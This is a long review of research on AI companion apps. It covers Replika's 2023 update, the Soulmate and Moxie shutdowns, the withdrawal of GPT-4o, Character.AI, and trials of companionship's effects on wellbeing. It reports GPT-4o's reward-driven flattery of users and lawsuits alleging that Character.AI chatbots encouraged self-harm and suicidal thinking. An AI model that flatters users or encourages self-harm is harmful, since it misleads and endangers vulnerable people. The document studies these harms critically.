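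OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but this is unproven because OpenAI published no test that separated the effects.

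Before the release, users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, and it did well on OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

KRAFTON's testers could judge an AI teammate after a few matches, but a ChatGPT user rates a flattering answer before seeing the results of acting on it, such as by sending an angry email it encouraged. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B test results are good.

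## Replika's 2023 update and other companions that changed or ended

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it corrected a product that people used every day. Two years earlier, Luka had made its own correction to its companion app, Replika, and many customers reacted as if a partner had died or left them.

### The removal of erotic role-play

Replika users design a character and chat with it, and it forms "memories" from their conversations. The character can be a friend or, with a subscription, a partner or spouse. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and that about half of users had a romantic relationship with their Replika.

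On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka, Replika's developer, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, for users everywhere. Replikas that had answered sexual messages in kind now replied "let's change the subject".

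Luka gave no warning, and users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let only people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play.

Users mostly blamed Luka, not their Replikas. Reissman's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes research by Arelí Rocha, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania who read several years of posts on the main Replika forum. Many users thought a filter was overwriting what their companions really wanted to say. They urged one another to be gentle with their companions and to reassure the companions that the scripted refusals were not their fault.

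### Reddit before and after the update

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They used language models to classify the mood of each post and a dictionary of phrases such as "I feel alone" to identify posts about mental health.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
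| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%. To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers compared this change with the change over the same weeks of 2022. The average daily negative share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 12 points. A comparison with an ordinary Replika update in June 2023 gave an estimate of 15 points.

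Something clearly upset forum users that February, but it is harder to say how many. Posting quadrupled, so some of the extra negativity may have come from people who had seldom posted before and came to complain. The 63 posts about mental health came from at most 63 of the 3,784 people who posted, or under 2%. The apparent rise in joyful posts was misleading, because many were jokes, ironic remarks or tips for getting round the filter.

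The researchers also checked some of the classifications by hand. Of 100 posts that the program labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it with the total loss of a Replika. Of another 100, chosen because they seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned such problems and 32 blamed the changes to Replika. The programs therefore overcounted distress, but people who did describe a mental health problem nearly always attributed it to the update.

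### Closeness and anticipated mourning

In a survey posted on Replika forums, 101 users rated eight relationships, ranging from a stranger to a close family member. They rated how much they could count on each one, how satisfied they were with it, and how close they felt, which they showed by choosing one of seven pictures of overlapping circles. On all three measures, Replika scored higher than a close friend and every other relationship except a close family member. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "best human friend", but users rated a close friend, not a best friend.

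The Replika users surveyed were committed customers, and 72% had a monthly subscription. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. The survey can't show whether Replika had displaced their friends or made up for a lack of them.

For a second survey, Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit 120 users through the company's official channels. Participants imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn it and how disappointed they would be. They expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47) or any other product on the list. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika (both about 75), even though they would mourn the app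 less. These are predictions, and people can misjudge how they will feel.

### Whether it was still the same companion

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that people mourned because they felt the original companion was gone, even though the app still worked. To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion still thought and acted as before, while others read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original.

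| Imagined update | Mourning without a way back | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a companion that had turned cold, but mourning remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. When the companion hadn't changed, the same option increased mourning. The researchers suggest that the offer made people wonder whether the update had altered something they hadn't noticed.

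In another experiment, 302 users imagined improvements.

| Imagined update | No longer the same companion | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better at understanding language and emotions | 46 | 21 |
| Able to talk with 8,000 people at once and love 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

Participants rated both kinds of update as technical improvements. Better language skills made the companion seem considerably less like the same individual, but caused only slightly more mourning. Grief therefore depended more on whether the change damaged the relationship than on whether it altered the companion's identity.

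Using statistical analysis, the researchers attribute much of the mourning to the perceived loss of identity. This attribution is less secure, because someone upset by the scenario could have rated both highly.

### What the update identifies as a cause

The forum data support the claim that Luka's actions in early February 2023 caused distress among people who posted about Replika. They don't show which action was responsible, because several things changed at once. Subscribers lost a feature they had paid for, and scripts with what Rocha calls a corporate tone interrupted the companion's usual voice. Luka hadn't announced the changes in advance, and the Italian order arrived on the date the researchers use for the update, so some users may have feared that the whole app would close. The company may also have adjusted its filters several times afterwards.

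Some free users said that their Replikas' personalities had changed too, although they had never had access to erotic role-play. Comparing free users with subscribers could therefore help separate the loss of the feature from the loss of a familiar personality. If distress rose equally in both groups, the missing feature probably mattered little. But a larger rise among subscribers would be ambiguous, because subscribers may also have invested more in their companions, and in another of the researchers' experiments, people who had invested more in a companion mourned its changes more.

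The reversal in March does not separate the loss of the feature from the loss of the old personality either, because it restored both together. People who joined on 31 January got their companions back, while those who joined a day later did not. Using this cut-off as a natural experiment would reveal little about losing a partner of two years, because anyone who joined near it had known the original Replika for only a few days before the update.

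The experiment with the cold companion is more useful here because it did not mention sex, and coldness alone still made people expect to mourn. Most of those participants saw their companion as a friend and paid nothing for it, which suggests that the reaction is not limited to subscribers who had lost a sexual feature. It is unknown how much of the real distress in February came from each cause.

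### Soulmate and Moxie

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down in September 2023. According to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, users had about a week to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. One man, called Mike in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, told her he felt he was losing the love of his life. A few were only disappointed, according to the Syracuse University iSchool.

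Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and most of those Banks studied used it to save their companion's personality so that they could recreate it on another platform, often with the companion's help. Replika's users had no such notice, but they could still hope for a reversal, while Soulmate's users knew the shutdown was permanent.

Moxie was a physical robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. It depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied, which ran out of money in 2024 when a funding round collapsed. Embodied announced the closure in advance and introduced OpenMoxie, a project meant to let owners keep the robot's basic functions working. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues in which the shutdown still placed heavy emotional and technical burdens on families. Moxie's owners had to explain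 the closure to a small child while the robot was still in the house, whereas an adult who loses a chatbot can read the company's announcement.

### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one model within a general-purpose product, so people could keep using ChatGPT after it was removed. The following timeline is from Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days as an option for paying users. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February.

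Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user described losing a "partner in my creative business" without notice.

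Lai argues that private complaints turned into a campaign about rights because the change was forced. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 52%. This fits the theory that people resist most when someone takes away a freedom, but the two measures are closely related, because writing that OpenAI forced a change on you is already close to complaining about your rights.

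Wu followed the protest for eight months and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% called for access to GPT-4o, and only about 1% called for compensation or similar redress. These percentages are provisional because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, and so far one person has checked its coding of reasons on a sample of 200.

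Both collections came from a small number of very active people. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, an average of about ten posts each. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, roughly 80,000 for every account in Wu's data. The results also depend on which posts were chosen. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 38% of 76 English posts and 78% of 74 Japanese ones, so even the two English samples disagree, and neither measures the share of GPT-4o users who were attached to it.

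### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were using. Safety or legal requirements prompted 15 of these, including Character.AI's removal of minors from open-ended chat, and commercial or organisational reasons prompted 11. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

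For 19 of these events, the researchers had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before with the two weeks after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in mood. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by about 10%, of stress by 6% and of suicidal thoughts by 12%, although the range of uncertainty for the last estimate includes no change. If 2% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

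These effects were found by a program that classified what people wrote, not by measuring anyone's health. The list of events also exaggerates the typical effect. Do and colleagues included a change only if users had publicly reacted badly to it or the companion had disappeared completely, so updates that nobody minded could not lower the average.

Comparisons between the events are more informative. Events that removed something central to the relationship produced larger immediate increases in lonely and suicidal language than those that left it intact. When companies offered no practical help, the initial rise in the odds of lonely language was about 49% greater, though with only 19 events the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which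 a warning before the end of an interaction reduced feelings of loss. The results may differ because a week's notice, as at Soulmate, counted as adequate in the field data but may be too short to help much.

Two large Chinese chatbots offer a better comparison. Sixth Tone reports that both dropped their companion features on 15 July 2026, the day new rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect. Alibaba's Qwen ended the features immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Because both acted on the same day in response to the same rules, researchers could make a difference-in-differences estimate from what their users wrote or did before and after.

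### Moving a companion elsewhere

Some people believe that a companion can survive a move to another product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) draws on about 800 posts about companions ending, taken from five Reddit forums. Many users distinguished the companion from the company and the model that produced it. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Others exported chat logs, character descriptions and prompts to carry over what they called the companion's essence.

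Other users thought a move was impossible. One GPT-4o protester quoted by Lai wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Lai found few stories of people moving to other products, and only 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that people who identify a companion with a particular model can't move it elsewhere, so they can only protest. The numbers are also low because people who had moved successfully had less reason to post under #keep4o.

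Trying to recover a companion can also prolong the loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who accepted it as final were more likely to reflect and move on. One user kept loading old conversations into a new chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) followed an autistic businesswoman whose Replika, Xander, lost his memory and manner of speaking after an update. She tried prompts from other users, then ChatGPT, Nomi and Gemini, but none restored the bond. She also refused to delete Xander and kept paying for subscriptions, so she would have looked like a loyal customer in Luka's revenue figures.

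### People who leave without a protest

Most relationships with companions probably end less dramatically, when the user gets bored, meets a partner or changes phones. Companies publish little about this. Chai, for instance, reported how much its reward models improved 30-day retention, but not what share of users stayed.

Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, cite more than 20 million Replika downloads by early 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues give 2.5 million active users. If both figures are about right, roughly seven out of eight downloads had not produced a current user. The figures come from different dates, some people download an app twice, and "active" can mean many things, so this is not a retention rate. Still, it suggests that far more people tried Replika and left than stayed.

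Henriksen and colleagues, who analysed 111 forum posts and their comments, point out that such data leave out anyone who doesn't discuss Replika in public. The 3,784 people in the study of the 2023 update amount to about one in 660 active users. Someone who found the sexual content unwelcome and was glad to lose it had little reason to join an angry discussion. Surveys on the forums also tend to miss people who have lost interest in a companion, since they seldom visit a forum about it.

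Forum posts can overstate how many people leave a companion in distress, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 800 people stop using a companion in a year, with 700 drifting away and 100 leaving in distress. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second post about it on a forum, the forum receives 7 posts from the first group and 20 from the second. Distress would then appear in 74% of the posts, although only 12.5% of the people who left had felt it.

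Leaving by choice can also be hard. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who spent more and more time role-playing as a prince protected by a female knight. He uninstalled the app for the sake of his family and then felt "empty". They found that users felt a greater sense of closure when they had chosen the ending, but this evidence again comes from people who wrote about their experiences. Some apps put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye, but anyone can delete an app without saying so, which leaves no conversation to study.

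In April 2023, Luka could have surveyed a random sample of its January users, including those who had since left. Their answers would have shown how many had mourned, how many had hardly noticed the update, and how many had already stopped using Replika for other reasons.

### Correcting a system that people are attached to

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional responsiveness can lead its users to oppose its retirement, even if the model has no wish to survive.

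The problem is greatest when the developer wants to correct the attachment itself. According to Wu, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Users who relied on GPT-4o for comfort may have experienced that improvement as a loss, and asking them whether the new model was better would not have settled whether the change was right.

So far, attachment has delayed changes more often than it has prevented them. After first removing GPT-4o, OpenAI kept it available for about six months, then retired it even though posting had reached its highest level. Luka's reversal was more complete for the customers it covered. Soulmate and Moxie ended despite their users' distress because the companies were no longer willing or able to run them. Attachment was only part of the reason for the delay in retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that some people needed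 time to move existing uses to another model. Users who say that the replacement writes worse may also be right, and a developer who treats every protest as a symptom of dependence will miss real faults in the new version.

Letting users return to the old version reduces mourning in experiments, and Hollis recommends it along with at least 30 days' notice. This option suits a change of style, but if the old version is unsafe, the people most attached to it are likely to be the ones who keep it. When fixing a safety problem, a developer could instead try to change less at once. Luka might have explained the change beforehand and had each Replika decline sexual role-play in its usual voice, instead of interrupting it with a script. Nobody has tested how much distress that would have avoided, though the experiment with the cold companion suggests that manner matters a great deal.

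When a retirement is final, the developer should say so clearly, because hope of a reversal seems to keep some people trying to repair what they have lost. OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 may have encouraged that hope the following February. Planning the ending before anyone is attached also helps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start, including one in the form of a cloud. Luka, by contrast, had sold subscriptions "for life", which gave its customers good reason to expect their companions to last.

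## Character.AI and the effect of companions on their users

Grief at losing a companion is poor evidence of whether companions help or harm their users, because people can grieve for one that never improved their lives. Researchers have studied the question more directly with surveys, donated chats and randomised trials. Their answers depend heavily on the method, as research on Character.AI users shows.

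### User-made characters and young users

On Character.AI, people create chatbot characters and talk to those others have made. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports more than 10 million characters. They range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a court notice from state attorneys general cites more than 20 million monthly users.

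Many of those users seem to be young. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) finds that 21% of the popular chatbots whose descriptions gave an age included a character aged 13 to 17. This is indirect evidence, since adults also write teenage characters.

A 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Other families also sued. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It limited their chat time in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*).

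Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes a further legal complaint, from Kentucky, about conversations in 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour, but the company had added safety measures by then. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warns that the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that the company adopted its restriction on minors voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse it.

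The lawsuits concern particular people, so their allegations could be true even if companions had no effect on the average user. Most of the research measures averages, and the two main surveys of Character.AI users included only adults.

### A survey joined to donated chats

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Participants earned $4 each, and 237 of them donated chats for another $20 each. The donated chats contained 464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions.

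The researchers measured companionship in three ways, with very different results.

| Sign of companionship | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose companionship as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants |
| Described a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of participants |
| Donated at least one companionship-oriented chat | 92.9% of donors |

The chats therefore revealed a use that few people named as their main purpose. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of donated sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. However, language models summarised and labelled the sessions, and many Character.AI chats are fiction. If a user plays a knight who comforts a grieving widow, the session may count as emotional support even though the user isn't grieving.

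Donors also chose which chats to donate, and had to install a browser extension to do it. They may have held back embarrassing chats, and casual users may not have bothered to donate, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

Wellbeing was the average of six answers, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower, about the same as the gap between single people and people in relationships (0.47). The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower wellbeing. But three of the six questions are about social ties, so people who turn to a chatbot because they lack company will tend to score lower whatever effect the chatbot has.

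People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. The intensity score combined time per day and number of chatbots with five questions on emotional connection and daily routine, so it partly reflects how much people liked their chatbots. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between companionship users and others widened as intensity rose. Their estimates show how wellbeing changed with each standard deviation of intensity, a common unit for comparing scores:

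other users: +0.30

companionship users: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

The gap widened because wellbeing rose with intensity of use among other users but stayed flat among companionship users, which is weaker evidence of harm than a decline would be. Telling the chatbot more personal things was a worse sign, because it went with slightly higher wellbeing among other users (+0.08) but lower wellbeing among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions instead.

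### Loneliness as a cause of companion use

Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Low wellbeing could therefore be a cause of companion use rather than a result of it, which is called reverse causation. For example, if chatbots had no effect on anyone, but lonely people were four times as likely as others to use them for companionship, companion users would still be lonelier on average than other people.

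| | Number of people | Wellbeing | Number who seek companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200 | 3 | 60 |
| Not lonely | 800 | 5 | 60 |

The 120 companionship users have an average wellbeing of 4.0, and the other 880 people average about 4.7. A survey would show a gap of about 0.7 even though the chatbots had no effect. If the chatbots had instead raised every companionship user's wellbeing by 0.3, those users would still have a lower average than everyone else.

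Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that something like this accounts for part of their result. The gap fell from 0.48 to 0.22 in a calculation that allowed for the size of people's social networks. That calculation also left out intensity of use, so the change does not come from social networks alone.

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. Participants answered up to four surveys over a year (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more for social purposes later tended to feel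 more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence for the reverse, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

A second study of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 adults and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensely people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later. But people who were still using chatbots heavily reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company.

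The estimated loss of wellbeing from chatbot users spending less time with other people is small. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and one standard deviation more in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing. Even that may not be an effect of chatbots, because the study measured in-person time only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone whose friends had moved away could have seen fewer people, felt worse and only then chatted more.

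Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had tended to report lower wellbeing and less intensive use at the start. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot fully replace the missing data.

The second survey also provides a rare figure on people who quietly stop using chatbots. About a quarter (108 of the 439) had stopped. Intensive users were less likely to stop, but those who had come mainly for companionship were no more or less likely to than anyone else.

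### Chatbots compared with other activities

Random assignment deals with reverse causation, but the result still depends on what the other group does.

The most favourable results come from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) measured loneliness before and after people used a chatbot. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

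One of the experiments lasted a week. On four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after talking to the chatbot than people in the control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins made people feel cared for. The analysis included only participants who completed all seven days, so it may leave out some who found the chats unhelpful. The experiment is good evidence that a chat can make people feel less lonely that day, but it does not show that they were less lonely a month later.

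A longer comparison was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of 296 first-semester students. Each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

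This may not contradict the finding that a chatbot is as good as a stranger, because a new student's partner did not remain a stranger for two weeks. The review notes that the students had first met briefly in person. They attended the same university and could become friends or introduce each other to friends. A chatbot might match a stranger's conversation on the first day and still offer none of this by the fourteenth. The review also says it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats, so one with a good memory might have done better.

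*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day on one or the other. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who used it reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. If companions satisfied the need for company, one would expect that desire to weaken. The reported desire doesn't show that they met anyone.

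### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people for 28 days. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. These combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked).

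Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent socialising with people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays, as the researchers acknowledge.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign the extra time. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Someone going through a bad month may have talked longer because of it, so this result, like a survey's, can't establish that the extra time caused the differences, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

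The comparison of voice with text has a less obvious flaw. Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for the same amount of time. But voice led people to chat longer, averaging 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day for the two voices, compared with 4.4 for text. Six minutes a day was therefore ordinary for a voice user but high for a text user, so matching people on time may have paired ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would have avoided this.

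OpenAI paired the trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content, without anyone reading them. It compared a random sample of voice mode users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also drew on 4,076 survey replies.

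Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though most did not, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. The platform data cover heavy users, who will be rare in a trial of short daily chats. However, reverse causation is again possible.

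### A month with relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta had released for others to modify. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards a particular kind of behaviour, and added it in different amounts:

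new activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1 the chatbot was very warm, joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector let the researchers adjust the behaviour in small steps, and users could not easily talk the chatbot out of it.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

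The table gives the average difference between relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) and relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the month-long trial. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
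| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 |
| Social health | +0.04 |

People became more attached to the friendlier versions, but the differences in helpfulness and in both kinds of health could be due to chance. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough that an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

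The appeal of the friendlier versions also faded. They were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same month. Kirk and colleagues note that developers usually train chatbots on preferences from single conversations, where a relationship-seeking chatbot looks best. Developers who do this would overestimate how much people will like the chatbot later.

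Kirk and colleagues classify 23.0% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. This percentage means little on its own, since a quarter of participants would have shown this combination if both trends had gone up or down at random. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The evidence for this difference is modest, with a p-value of .025 in a one-sided test for an increase.

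People assigned emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional chats failed to provide a benefit rather than doing direct harm. This interpretation is less certain because it depends on comparing two trials, and they had not randomly assigned people between them.

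### Dose, duration and type of user

Differences in daily time with a chatbot could explain the conflicting results. The trials mostly involved five to ten minutes a day, far less than a devoted companion user may spend. Kirk and colleagues randomised how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, and found that attachment peaked at a moderate level (λ = 0.5) and was lower at λ = 1. But none of these trials randomly assigned some people to five minutes a day and others to two hours, so the claim that heavy use causes harm rests on data from people who chose to use chatbots heavily.

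The length of the studies explains more of the difference in their results. The clearest benefits appeared immediately after a conversation, and the trials of two to four weeks found no lasting improvement from the chatbot itself. Comparing a one-week study with a four-week one is risky because they also used different chatbots, people and questions. But Kirk and colleagues followed the same people throughout, and the improvement in mood after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot shrank over the month. A companion can therefore make someone feel better after most conversations without making them less lonely by the end of the month. The year-long surveys found slightly worse outcomes among people who kept using chatbots, but they were not randomised, so they don't show that a neutral effect at one month becomes harmful by twelve.

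The type of user probably also matters, though findings differ on how. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey found no sign that companionship made up for a small social network, but *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study in Japan in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had used one became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Results from a trial that assigns a chatbot to people who never wanted one may not apply to those who seek one out.

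Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose that companions seriously harmed one user in 1,000 and had no effect on the rest. A trial with 981 people would contain about one such case, too few to detect, and its organisers would probably step in if they noticed it. Among 20 million monthly users, there would be 20,000 such cases. The trials make large average effects from short daily chats unlikely, but they do not contradict the claims of the families suing Character.AI.

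### The restriction on minors as a natural experiment

The end of open-ended chat for under-18s could provide evidence on the two groups the trials mostly miss: minors and people who chose a companion for themselves. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used it as a natural experiment. The 2026 follow-up survey of Character.AI users was under way when the restriction took effect but included only adults.

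A difference-in-differences study could compare users aged 17 with users aged 18, who are similar in most ways but kept their access. The baseline measurements would have to predate 29 October 2025, because the company announced the restriction that day and began to limit minors' chat time soon afterwards.

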